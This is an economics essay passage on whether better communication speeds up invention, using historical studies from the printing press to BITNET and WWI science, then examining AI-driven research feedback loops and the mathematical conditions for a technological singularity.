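Johannes Gutenberg set up the first press with movable type in Mainz around 1450, and over the next fifty years the price of books fell by two-thirds. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) tested whether European cities that had a press by 1500 then grew faster than similar cities without one. He used population as a sign of prosperity because income figures don't exist for individual cities. Among 495 cities, those with an early press grew 0.19 log points more between 1500 and 1600, which left them about 21% larger than they would otherwise have been. They had grown no faster than the others in the century before.

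Printers might have picked cities that were about to thrive, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to try to separate the effect of the press from that of the choice of city. Few people outside Mainz knew how to cast metal type, so cities close to Mainz were more likely to get a press early. Distance from Mainz had no clear connection with a city's growth before printing. Using only the differences in adoption that distance explains, Dittmar estimated that a press added 0.58 log points, or 78%, to a city's growth over the century. The margin of error on this larger estimate is very wide, from almost no effect to a tripling.

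Dittmar's results are stronger evidence about trade than about invention. Ports with a press grew far faster than ports without one, but inland the advantage was small and could have been due to chance. He attributes this pattern to the arithmetic books and merchants' manuals that printers published, which taught people to work out interest, convert currencies and keep accounts. He thinks print probably did less to spread industrial techniques, because these mostly travelled with skilled workers.

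For science, the best early test is the British postal reform of 1840. Postage had been expensive and had risen with distance, until Parliament replaced it with a flat charge of one penny. Letters were then the main way to communicate over long distances, and scientists wrote many of them. More than 4,900 letters survive from Michael Faraday's correspondence alone. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Hanlon, Heblich and colleagues, 2022) traced the scientists who wrote 389 articles in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* from 1830 to 1849, along with the living scientists they cited. Citations increased most between places where postage had fallen most. The cost of communicating had reduced citations between distant scientists, and the reform removed about 70% of that effect.

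The study's evidence on patents is more important, because a scientist who starts citing a colleague in Edinburgh hasn't necessarily discovered more. Hanlon and colleagues also mapped 7,172 patents from England and Wales. Towns where the reform most improved access to correspondents went on to produce more patents, even after the economists allowed for the new railways. Filing a patent cost at least four times what the average person produced in a year, which would have discouraged trivial ones. The comparison shows that some towns pulled ahead of others, but not how much invention increased in the country as a whole.

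A later American postal reform supports the same conclusion. According to Quartz's *What a 19th century post office reform teaches us about urban innovation*, cities where the postal service had been reformed were about 50% more likely to file any joint patents. This reform only made the service better run, and the cost of a letter did not change with distance.

The best-known study of the telegraph's effects is about cotton. In 2018 the economist Claudia Steinwender examined daily cotton prices in New York and Liverpool before and after the Atlantic cable of 1866, which cut the delay in news from about ten days to one. The average price gap between the two ports fell by about a third, and cotton exports rose by more than a third. Merchants made better decisions with fresher news, but her data can't show whether anyone invented more as a result.

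The closest modern equivalent of the penny post is BITNET, an early computer network that offered email, mailing lists and file transfer. It linked three universities in 1981 and 365 in the United States by 1990. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) examined 16,495 papers from 270 American universities, published in seven electrical engineering journals. Once two universities had both joined BITNET, their researchers were about 40% more likely to write papers together. Middle-ranking universities gained most, mainly by working with top-ranking ones, especially those nearby. Email seems to have added to face-to-face contact more than replaced it.

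Agrawal and Goldfarb looked at a fixed set of journals, so they measured who worked together, not total output. In *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) used patents to measure output, comparing areas around universities that had joined BITNET with areas around universities that would join later. Joining added 0.3 university patents a year for every 100,000 people living nearby. The increase came from inventors who had not worked together before, from patents that drew on scientific research, and from universities outside big cities. Patenting did not change at companies without university links, whose inventors had no access to the network, as one would expect if BITNET caused the increase.

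The average university patent, however, received fewer citations after BITNET arrived and was more similar to existing patents. An earlier study by Chris Forman and Nicolas van Zeebroeck found that basic internet access had no effect on the productivity of inventors in firms. Wernsdorf and colleagues, who cite that study, suggest that BITNET made a bigger difference because communicating had been so much harder before it. If so, the gain from each new medium depends on how hard it was to communicate with the previous one.

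### The split in science after 1914

The First World War provides a test of the reverse case, in which communication between scientists got worse. Before 1914 scientists exchanged journals and attended conferences across Europe and the Atlantic. The war divided them into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, and journals from the other side arrived late or not at all. After the war Allied scientists prolonged the interruption by boycotting their German and Austrian colleagues. *Threats to scientific progress* (2018) dates its end to 1926.

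Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, combined two worldwide lists of university scientists with the contents of 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After the First World War began, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Scientists went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers as before, so they apparently cited the newer ones less because they hadn't seen them, rather than out of spite.

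To measure the effect, the economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists in the first group also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms of the kind that later appeared in patents. The result held when the economists left out chemists, many of whom had gone to work on weapons.

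This is the strongest evidence that communication speeds up invention, because it covers the quality of discoveries as well as their number, and the comparison is within countries at war. It also shows that a small part of the literature matters most, since losing access to the top 1% of papers did at least twice as much damage as losing access to the top 3%.

The output of scientists with above-average records fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of other scientists. This is partly because productive people have more output to lose. But it also fits the idea that intelligence and communication multiply each other's effects, so that able people gain most from seeing what others have done.

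### Isolated societies

Kremer, whose growth model assumes that more people produce more ideas, tested this over a much longer timescale. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island from the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa. If progress depends on how many people are connected, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By Kremer's figures, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre by 1500, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. The population of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

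The order matches Kremer's prediction, but there are only five cases, and they differ in many ways besides size. Australia is largely desert and had few plants or animals that people could domesticate. Tasmania probably had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived, which makes it more densely populated than the mainland, contrary to the prediction. His figure of 14 million people for the Americas is also well below many recent estimates, though the Old World would still come first if those estimates were used.

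Tasmania became the best-known case because its people seem to have lost technology as well as failing to gain it. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older sites but not in those of the last few thousand years, and Europeans described a toolkit of only about two dozen items. In 2004 Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most fall short, by an average of α, but they vary, and β measures how much. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does better than the model they copied. With N people, average skill changes in each generation by

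−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill declines if this is negative and improves if it is positive. If α is nine times β, for example, the break-even population is about 4,600. A group of 4,000 would slowly lose the skill, but would start to improve it if reconnected with another group of the same size.

Critics dispute both the model and the history. Dwight Read argued that simple tools suited the way Tasmanians lived, since hunter-gatherers tend to make complex tools where getting food is risky. Other archaeologists have suggested that fishing was a poor use of time on an island with plenty of seals and seabirds, whose fat was valuable in the cold. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected that people seldom learn from the single best expert in their society, and that the archaeological record doesn't show complexity rising and falling with population. These objections weaken Tasmania as proof,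 because a single case can't show whether its people forgot how to fish or no longer had a reason to.

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten fishing societies on islands in Oceania at about the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of fishing tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Between those extremes, the number of kinds of tool rises by an average of about 24% with each doubling of the population. Their data on contact between islands were less informative, because ten societies are too few to separate the effect of contact from that of population. Better tools could also have caused the larger populations, since people who catch more fish can feed more children.

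Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researchers set the size of each group. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned and improved their designs more often. The game lasted minutes rather than centuries, but the results confirm that Henrich's mechanism can work when people can observe one another.

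### When contact reduces variety

More contact between teams doesn't always help. Suppose ten teams are looking for a treatment, and each independent approach has a 10% chance of leading to the best one. If every team tries a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If most teams switch to a fairly good treatment that one team finds early, the group may try only two approaches, and the chance falls to 19%. Copying makes sense for each team because a fairly good treatment is better than none. But it leaves the group with fewer options, and the best treatment may require combining ideas that every team has dropped.

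Derex and Boyd demonstrated this in 2016 with another computer game, in which players combined ingredients to make remedies. Players could follow two promising lines of development, and the best remedies required elements of both. In fully connected groups, everyone could see everyone else's results, and the players soon converged on one line. Other groups of the same size were split into subgroups with only occasional contact. These subgroups followed different lines and later combined them, discovering complex remedies that the fully connected groups never found.

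The game was designed so that variety would help, and experiments with other problems have had different results. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online experiments in 2012 in which groups of 16 people searched a complicated landscape for the highest score. Groups in which information spread quickly did better, even though this kind of landscape was supposed to favour slow networks. In 2018 Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer gave groups of three a route-planning problem. Groups whose members saw each other's answers only some of the time found the best routes about as often as people working alone, and their average answers were about as good as those of people in constant contact. Contact seems to help most when people also have time to work alone.

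The split of 1914 did not bring the same benefit. The two camps' research became more different, judging by the titles of their papers, but scientists in the exposed fields produced fewer breakthroughs. Separation helps only if the groups later exchange what they have found, and these groups exchanged very little for twelve years.

Studies of present-day science suggest another drawback. In 2023, Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications. They called a paper disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the older work it was based on. Roughly 28% of papers by teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 22% when the team members were more than 600 kilometres apart. Members of remote teams mostly worked together on technical tasks, such as analysing data, and were less likely to come up with ideas together.

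Such a comparison can't show that video calls make people less original. Teams may choose to work remotely on projects that need many people and little new thinking, and some of those projects would not exist without cheap communication. But it does mean that when long-distance collaboration rises, as it did with BITNET, important discoveries rise by less. Consistent with this, Wernsdorf and colleagues found that BITNET brought more patents but fewer citations per patent.

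Crowding can have a similar effect across a whole field. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Researchers who can't read everything fall back on well-known papers, so new ideas are less likely to be noticed. Citations measure attention, not truth, and a mature field may rightly depend on a few classic results. Even so, a tenfold increase in published work did not bring a matching turnover of leading ideas.

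### AI and scientists' time

Scientists now use AI largely to draw on other people's knowledge. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. A chatbot that summarises an unfamiliar field helps its user in roughly the way a well-informed correspondent helped Faraday, but within seconds.

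*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, provides the broadest evidence on what scientists gain from using AI. It combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half the scientists said they used AI every day. On average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

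The scientists surveyed did not report a matching increase in discoveries. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* also reports that 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments and data collection. Among scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

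These are people's own estimates, and because the survey recruited through online panels, frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, because a laboratory with 50 plausible ideas can choose a better one to test than a laboratory with five, if it can tell which are promising. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the study had not examined the hypotheses' quality, though he suspected many were worth considering.

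The bottleneck depends on the field. A mathematician can complete the whole process at a desk, because a computer can check the proof. A biologist who uses AI to predict what a protein does still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which collects the views of ten of the company's researchers and engineers, likewise says that the biggest question for funders and policymakers is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

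AI may also reduce variety, as early copying did in the experiments. Gamble reports that most scientists in the survey said AI gave them more insights from other disciplines, but about half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. If thousands of laboratories ask the same few models what to investigate, they could converge on the same answers without communicating. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI what to study. When they have a specific question, they usually supply the idea themselves and ask AI to refine or evaluate it, which should preserve more variety.

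In a survey that formed part of the ChatGPT study, 98% of scientists expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the 250 respondents were answering a hypothetical question about a discovery that would take ten years without AI. Their answers are forecasts, so they don't show how much discovery has already sped up.

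### A higher level or faster growth

Most of these studies cover too short a period to distinguish a level effect from a growth effect. The postal study covers ten years after the reform, and the BITNET patent study covers the year a university joined and the next four. The printing study is the exception, because Dittmar followed cities for three centuries. The table compares the advantage he measured for cities with an early press to the advantage they would have had if they had kept growing faster by the same amount.

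| Period | Measured advantage (log points) | Advantage if the first century's lead in growth had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1600 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1500–1800 | 0.30 | 0.57 |

By 1800, cities with an early printing press were about 35% larger than they would have been without one. If the press had permanently raised their growth rate, they would have been about 77% larger. The sample changes slightly from row to row, but most of the advantage came in the first hundred years, as expected from a one-time gain in size.

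The advantage may also have stopped growing so quickly because the secret of casting type had leaked out by the middle of the sixteenth century, letting other cities set up their own presses. Printing might then have raised growth everywhere, which a comparison between cities would miss. But the evidence for Europe as a whole gives this little support. As Dittmar acknowledges, economists have found no sign of an effect from printing in overall productivity or income per head. Such poor data could hide a modest effect on growth, but a large one should have shown up over three centuries.

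Even a permanent increase in inventions per researcher may produce only a level effect. In the earlier example of research getting harder, doubling the productivity of a constant number of researchers raised growth only until technology had quadrupled. If research did not get harder, growth would stay doubled. The same improvement in communication can therefore raise growth temporarily or permanently, depending on how quickly discoveries become harder to make.

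Henrich's model is more favourable to the communication account, because a larger connected population improves its skills faster in every generation. But the benefit is logarithmic, so each doubling of the population adds the same amount, 0.69β, to the improvement per generation, whereas in Kremer's model it doubles the growth rate. In Henrich's model, connecting two villages of 500 people would therefore help as much as connecting two continents of 500 million. Once everyone was in contact, skill would keep growing steadily, but the growth would speed up only if the population increased.

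Overall, the evidence supports the claim that better communication speeds up invention, at least for a time, and the evidence is especially strong for science. It favours level effects over growth effects, though only the printing study covered a long enough period to help much in distinguishing them. Level effects could still add up to continuous growth if new communication media kept arriving. Runaway growth would require each new medium to bring a larger gain than the last or arrive after a shorter gap, and the internet's apparent lack of effect on inventors in firms counts against this.

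AI might break the pattern. Codreanu and colleagues discuss the possibility that it is an "invention of a method of invention", which would cause a lasting increase in growth by improving the process that produces all other inventions. The time savings they measured fall well short of that. A scientist who saves seven hours of a 40-hour week can do about 21% more work, or 15% more after spending a quarter of the saved time on checks. This is a one-time gain in output unless the savings keep increasing, which would require AI to take over the experiments and checks that now hold scientists up.

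## Whether the feedback is strong enough

Runaway growth requires the gains from better communication to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Economists usually compare such effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^a A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent a, which is at most 1, measures the duplication effect. If a is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.7 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent b measures diminishing returns to research. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL^a/A^b. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology therefore cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^b. To keep growth steady, the number of researchers has to grow b/a times as fast as technology.

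### How much communication would have to add

Jones's equation has no term for communication, but a simple illustration shows how one could enter. Suppose that N people do research, and that progress in technology improves their communication so much that they achieve what N × A^g researchers would have achieved without it. Putting this in place of L gives

dA/dt = δN^a A^(1 + ag − b)

Growth is super-exponential only if the exponent of A is greater than 1, which requires

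ag > b

The number g measures how much technology helps researchers by improving their communication. If g is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles what each researcher achieves. If g is 0.5, the same doubling increases what each researcher achieves by 41%.

The best-known estimates of b come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared the growth of various technologies with the research effort behind them. The table shows how much more productive each researcher would have to become with each doubling of technology for growth to accelerate. It assumes no duplication, so a is 1.

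| Field | b | Gain per researcher needed for each doubling of technology |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| Publicly traded US companies, by sales, three decades | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.1 | 8.6 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the published figure for the economy. The other figures come from a 2017 draft of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which put the economy's figure at 3.4. Allowing for duplication hardly changes the requirement on g. If a is 0.75, the estimate of b for the economy falls to 2.4, so g has to exceed 2.4/0.75, or 3.2. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gets nearly the same result from the same data, with a/b at about 0.32.

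Chips look like the best case for the communication feedback because their b is low, and they also carry most modern communication. But doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The estimate of b is low because chips improved so quickly. Research productivity fell by 7% a year while chips improved by about 35% a year, and 7/35 is 0.2.

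The requirements for chips and for the economy are closer in yearly terms than they appear in the table. Chips doubled in performance about every two years, so a 15% gain per doubling is about 7% a year. The economy's technology takes more than fifty years to double, so an 8.6-fold gain is about 4% a year. Research effort was growing at roughly these rates, so keeping growth steady without adding researchers would have required better communication to contribute as much as all the new researchers did.

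That gain would have had to come on top of whatever communication was already contributing. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, adjusted for the wages of skilled workers, and did not separate out the help researchers got from telephones or email. In the illustration's notation, they measured b − ag instead of b. Their result is positive for chips, companies and the economy, so in all three the communication feedback was too weak for runaway growth, even with the internet. Among the crops, only one of the two series for cotton is negative. These results are the most direct evidence on the strength of the feedback, and they count against a Singularity driven by better communication.

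*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) warns that this method is prone to error, especially with noisy data, but finds that it gives good results in the cases where Bloom and colleagues applied it. Jones's equation may also overstate the effect of adding researchers, because it assumes that doubling their number speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible. Extra researchers help only if people can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

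Better communication should make all of that easier, so it could raise both a and the number of effective researchers. But a can't exceed 1, its value when no work is duplicated. With b at 2.4, reaching that limit would lower the required g from 3.2 to 2.4, so doubling technology would still have to make each researcher more than five times as productive.

The condition also depends on the form of the equation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an alternative in which ideas don't get harder to find, but the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The logarithm of N × A^g is ln N + g ln A, so any positive g would make the growth rate rise as technology improved. But growth should then also have risen as the number of researchers increased, and at the frontier it has been steady for 150 years.

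### When better software creates researchers

The AI research feedback has an easier condition to meet, because better software can add researchers as well as helping the existing ones. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord sets out the reasoning behind several recent models. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently they use computing power. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power available. If programmers halve the computing that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. This makes g equal to 1 by definition. With C fixed, Jones's equation becomes

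dA/dt = δC^a A^(1 + a − b)

and growth is super-exponential if a is greater than b.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson framed this as a measurable quantity, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If that number is greater than one, each round of progress is more than enough to produce the next. The number corresponds to a/b, which is about 0.3 for the whole economy and 5 for chips, so much depends on whether AI software is more like the economy or chips.

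*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates it at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold.

Tadepalli adds a second condition. Under the formula L = CA, enough weak researchers are equal to a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would be able to do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks, and people have to do the rest. More efficient software supplies more AI labour, while more capable software increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and neither improvement can replace the other.

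Under Tadepalli's formula for the human bottleneck, unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most about six times what people would achieve alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine-tenths. The second limit is much higher because people can all concentrate on the remaining tenth, and because extra progress on the automated tasks partly makes up for slow progress on the others. But without more AI labour, a more capable system only spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

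Capability seems to be improving fast enough. Tadepalli estimates its return at 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the threshold is again 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving, and published estimates of that differ about tenfold. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth led to a lasting acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model doesn't cover shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which would make an acceleration less likely.

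Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three responses:

1. how much the efficiency of software improves with more research effort;
2. how much research effort increases with more capable AI;
3. how much AI's capability improves with more efficient software.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips. The paper puts the response of efficiency to research at 1 and the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. On these figures, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15% for the product to exceed 1.

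Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, the productivity gain that engineers attributed to AI rose from almost nothing to fourfold over roughly the same period. That is about 9% per point, which makes the product a little under 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey probably overstated the gain, but that the benefit of each extra point is increasing.

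Changing one input can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that the efficiency of AI software triples every year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold a year. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the requirement falls to about 7% a point, and the observed 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, each unit of it produces less, and the requirement is higher.

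Their result is compatible with Tadepalli's 49%, because a loop that can't sustain itself yet may be able to once AI does more of the research. But the estimates are too uncertain to show much more than that the AI research feedback is somewhere near the threshold.

Both calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, but in practice better AI earns money that pays for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic feedback and the benefits that one field of research brings to another. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from Forethought, gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration alone: about 50% for better software,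 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

Economic feedback can compensate for strongly diminishing returns to research. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that even with a/b at only 0.32, growth could run away if a 1% increase in everything an economy can build up raised output by at least 0.68%. Machines and buildings fall well short of this today, since they contribute only about a third of output and people contribute most of the rest. If AI could supply the labour too, an economy could build up nearly all its inputs and would easily meet the condition. Better communication doesn't create workers, so it can't help an economy meet the condition in this way.

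*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that a shortage of computing power for experiments or data for training could also slow AI research.

### Acceleration without infinity

Ord gives a general test for whether super-exponential growth leads to a finite-time singularity. Suppose that

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any positive function. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the total time that A needs to grow from its starting level, A₀, to infinity:

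t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, there is a finite-time singularity. If it is infinite, A never becomes infinite, however fast it grows.

The table applies the test to four cases. In each, A starts at e, or about 2.7, where its natural logarithm is 1.

| Speed of progress, f(A) | Time to reach one million | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12.8 | never |
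| A ln A | 2.6 | never |
| A (ln A)² | 0.93 | 1 |
| A² | 0.37 | 0.37 |

With f(A) = A, growth is exponential. With f(A) = A ln A, it is double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve. A then grows from 2.7 to 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. Squaring the logarithm, so that f(A) = A (ln A)², is enough to produce a singularity.

Ord suggests that the A ln A case could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because researchers learn only a little from each additional colleague. Henrich's model of skills makes this plausible, since the benefit of a larger connected group is also logarithmic in that model. Growth in the number of AI researchers could then accelerate indefinitely without reaching a singularity. But even slight diminishing returns to research would eventually outweigh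 the logarithm and make growth slower than exponential.

### How long the loop takes

The equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up the next one immediately, but feedback takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel from one to the other, so the volume rises in steps. Similarly, AI developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help develop the next one. The time each step takes is called the generation time.

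A singularity is much harder to reach if growth happens in discrete steps. Suppose that A starts at 1 and each step adds A². The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and so on. But if each step takes a year, A is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many steps have happened by then. If A instead grows continuously, following dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

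Ord proved that a stepwise loop has a finite-time singularity if and only if it meets two conditions:

- the generation times add up to a finite total;
- the gains add up to infinity.

Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the steps take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total is infinite, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many steps fit into about 20 months, and a gain of 1 at every step is enough for a singularity.

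In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AIs take over the work of doubling computer speeds and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, at which point the computers would be infinitely fast.

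This works only if the generation time can keep shrinking. The table compares Solomonoff's example with a version in which building new computers always takes at least three months.

| Doubling | Year completed, with no minimum time | Year completed, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 3 | 3 |
| 3rd | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5th | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6th | 3.938 | 4.25 |
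| 10th | 3.996 | 5.25 |

With the minimum, computers are 32 times as fast after four years as they were at the start. From then on, the growth rate no longer rises, but computers still improve exponentially, 16-fold every year.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. A new way of manufacturing chips takes decades to develop, and a new method of training a model takes months. An AI system can rewrite some of the software around it within seconds, but those fast improvements would soon run out if the rest of the system stayed the same. Ord therefore thinks growth might accelerate while machines replace people in the feedback loop, settle into a fast exponential once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off.

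Such growth could still produce a Singularity in the broader, non-mathematical sense. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's progress, even though the growth rate would never become infinite.

Ord's result also limits what present measurements can show, including those by Tadepalli and by Cunningham and colleagues, because whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future course of the feedback, not only on its strength so far. For example, AI capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date even though the growth looks hyperbolic.

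### The limits of human attention

Each turn of the communication feedback loop runs from one improvement in communication to the next one it helps bring about. A singularity would require the time between these improvements to shrink towards zero, but it shows no clear sign of shrinking. Samuel Morse's telegraph line opened in 1844, followed by the telephone in 1876, regular radio broadcasting in about 1920, television in 1936 and the World Wide Web in 1991. The gaps are 32, 44, 16 and 55 years, although the list is selective and leaves out many smaller improvements.

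Each exchange within the loop has become much faster, but most of the possible gain has already been made. A research paper of 10,000 words contains roughly 480,000 bits as ordinary text. At Heylighen's speeds, the telegraph of 1845 would have taken about 44 hours to send it, and a basic modem of 2007 took 8 seconds. Reading the paper takes about 40 minutes either way. Replacing the telegraph with the modem cut the total time from about 45 hours to about 40 minutes, and a fibre-optic cable can save at most another 8 seconds.

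People can't speed up their own part of the feedback much. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits of information a second on average, with little difference between languages. Japanese syllables carry less information than Vietnamese ones, but Japanese speakers produce more of them a second.

In 2025, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated an even lower rate of about 10 bits a second for human behaviour, in activities as different as typing and playing video games. For example, a fast typist enters 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of new information. Coupé's figure is higher partly because his team took less account of how well listeners can guess a word from context.

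These limits gradually weaken the feedback. When messages took weeks, faster media removed most of the delay. Once messages arrive instantly and fill all the time people have for reading, a faster medium adds nothing. In the illustration based on Jones's equation, g then falls towards zero and growth becomes slower than exponential again, unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

Language models can still help by finding and explaining the right text. But this gain has a limit too, because at best people would spend all their reading time on the most useful text available. People would still need time to understand it, decide what to do and try it out.

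The communication feedback among people fails both of Ord's conditions if it depends on each person absorbing more, because the generation time can't approach zero and the gains eventually run out. Machines can avoid these limits by reading one another's results directly, but progress then depends mainly on the AI research feedback.

### Distance between fast minds

Machines would face a different limit on communication, which is the time a signal takes to travel. The farthest point on the Earth's surface is about 20,000 kilometres away, and light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message takes at least 0.1 seconds to get there. People barely notice this delay, but to a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster it would feel like 100 seconds. The table shows how long a message would seem to take at several speeds of thought.

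| Speed of thought | Across a 100-metre building | To the other side of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0000005 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 1,000 times human | 0.0005 seconds | 100 seconds |
| 1 million times human | 0.5 seconds | 28 hours |
| 1 billion times human | 8 minutes | 3 years |

The actual delay is somewhat longer. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts it at 200 to 300 milliseconds for typical communication around the world. The essay compares life at a million times human speed to the age before the telegraph. Light would seem to travel at 300 metres a second, about as fast as a jet airliner, and minds could converse only with others in the same building. They would have to keep local copies of most of the internet because fetching a page from far away would seem to take a day or two. At a billion times human speed, a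 single mind would have to be no larger than a desktop computer, or its parts would be too far apart to think together.

A communication delay of 0.1 seconds doesn't prevent rapid progress, since it is negligible beside the months it takes to train a model or build a chip. Minds can also work on something else while they wait, or slow down when they want to talk. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem each sent about one message every 20 minutes. They would have to work about 12,000 times faster before the gap between their messages was as short as the delay.

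For minds much faster than that, distance would affect who worked with whom. Groups in the same building could exchange thousands of ideas before hearing from a group on another continent. The essay predicts that distant groups would develop separate cultures, as isolated human societies did when news travelled slowly. Some separation might be useful, since in Derex and Boyd's experiment partly connected groups found remedies that fully connected groups missed. But separation makes Heylighen's single global brain less likely, because the faster its parts could think, the longer the wait to hear from one another would seem to them.

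## Whether the transition is inevitable

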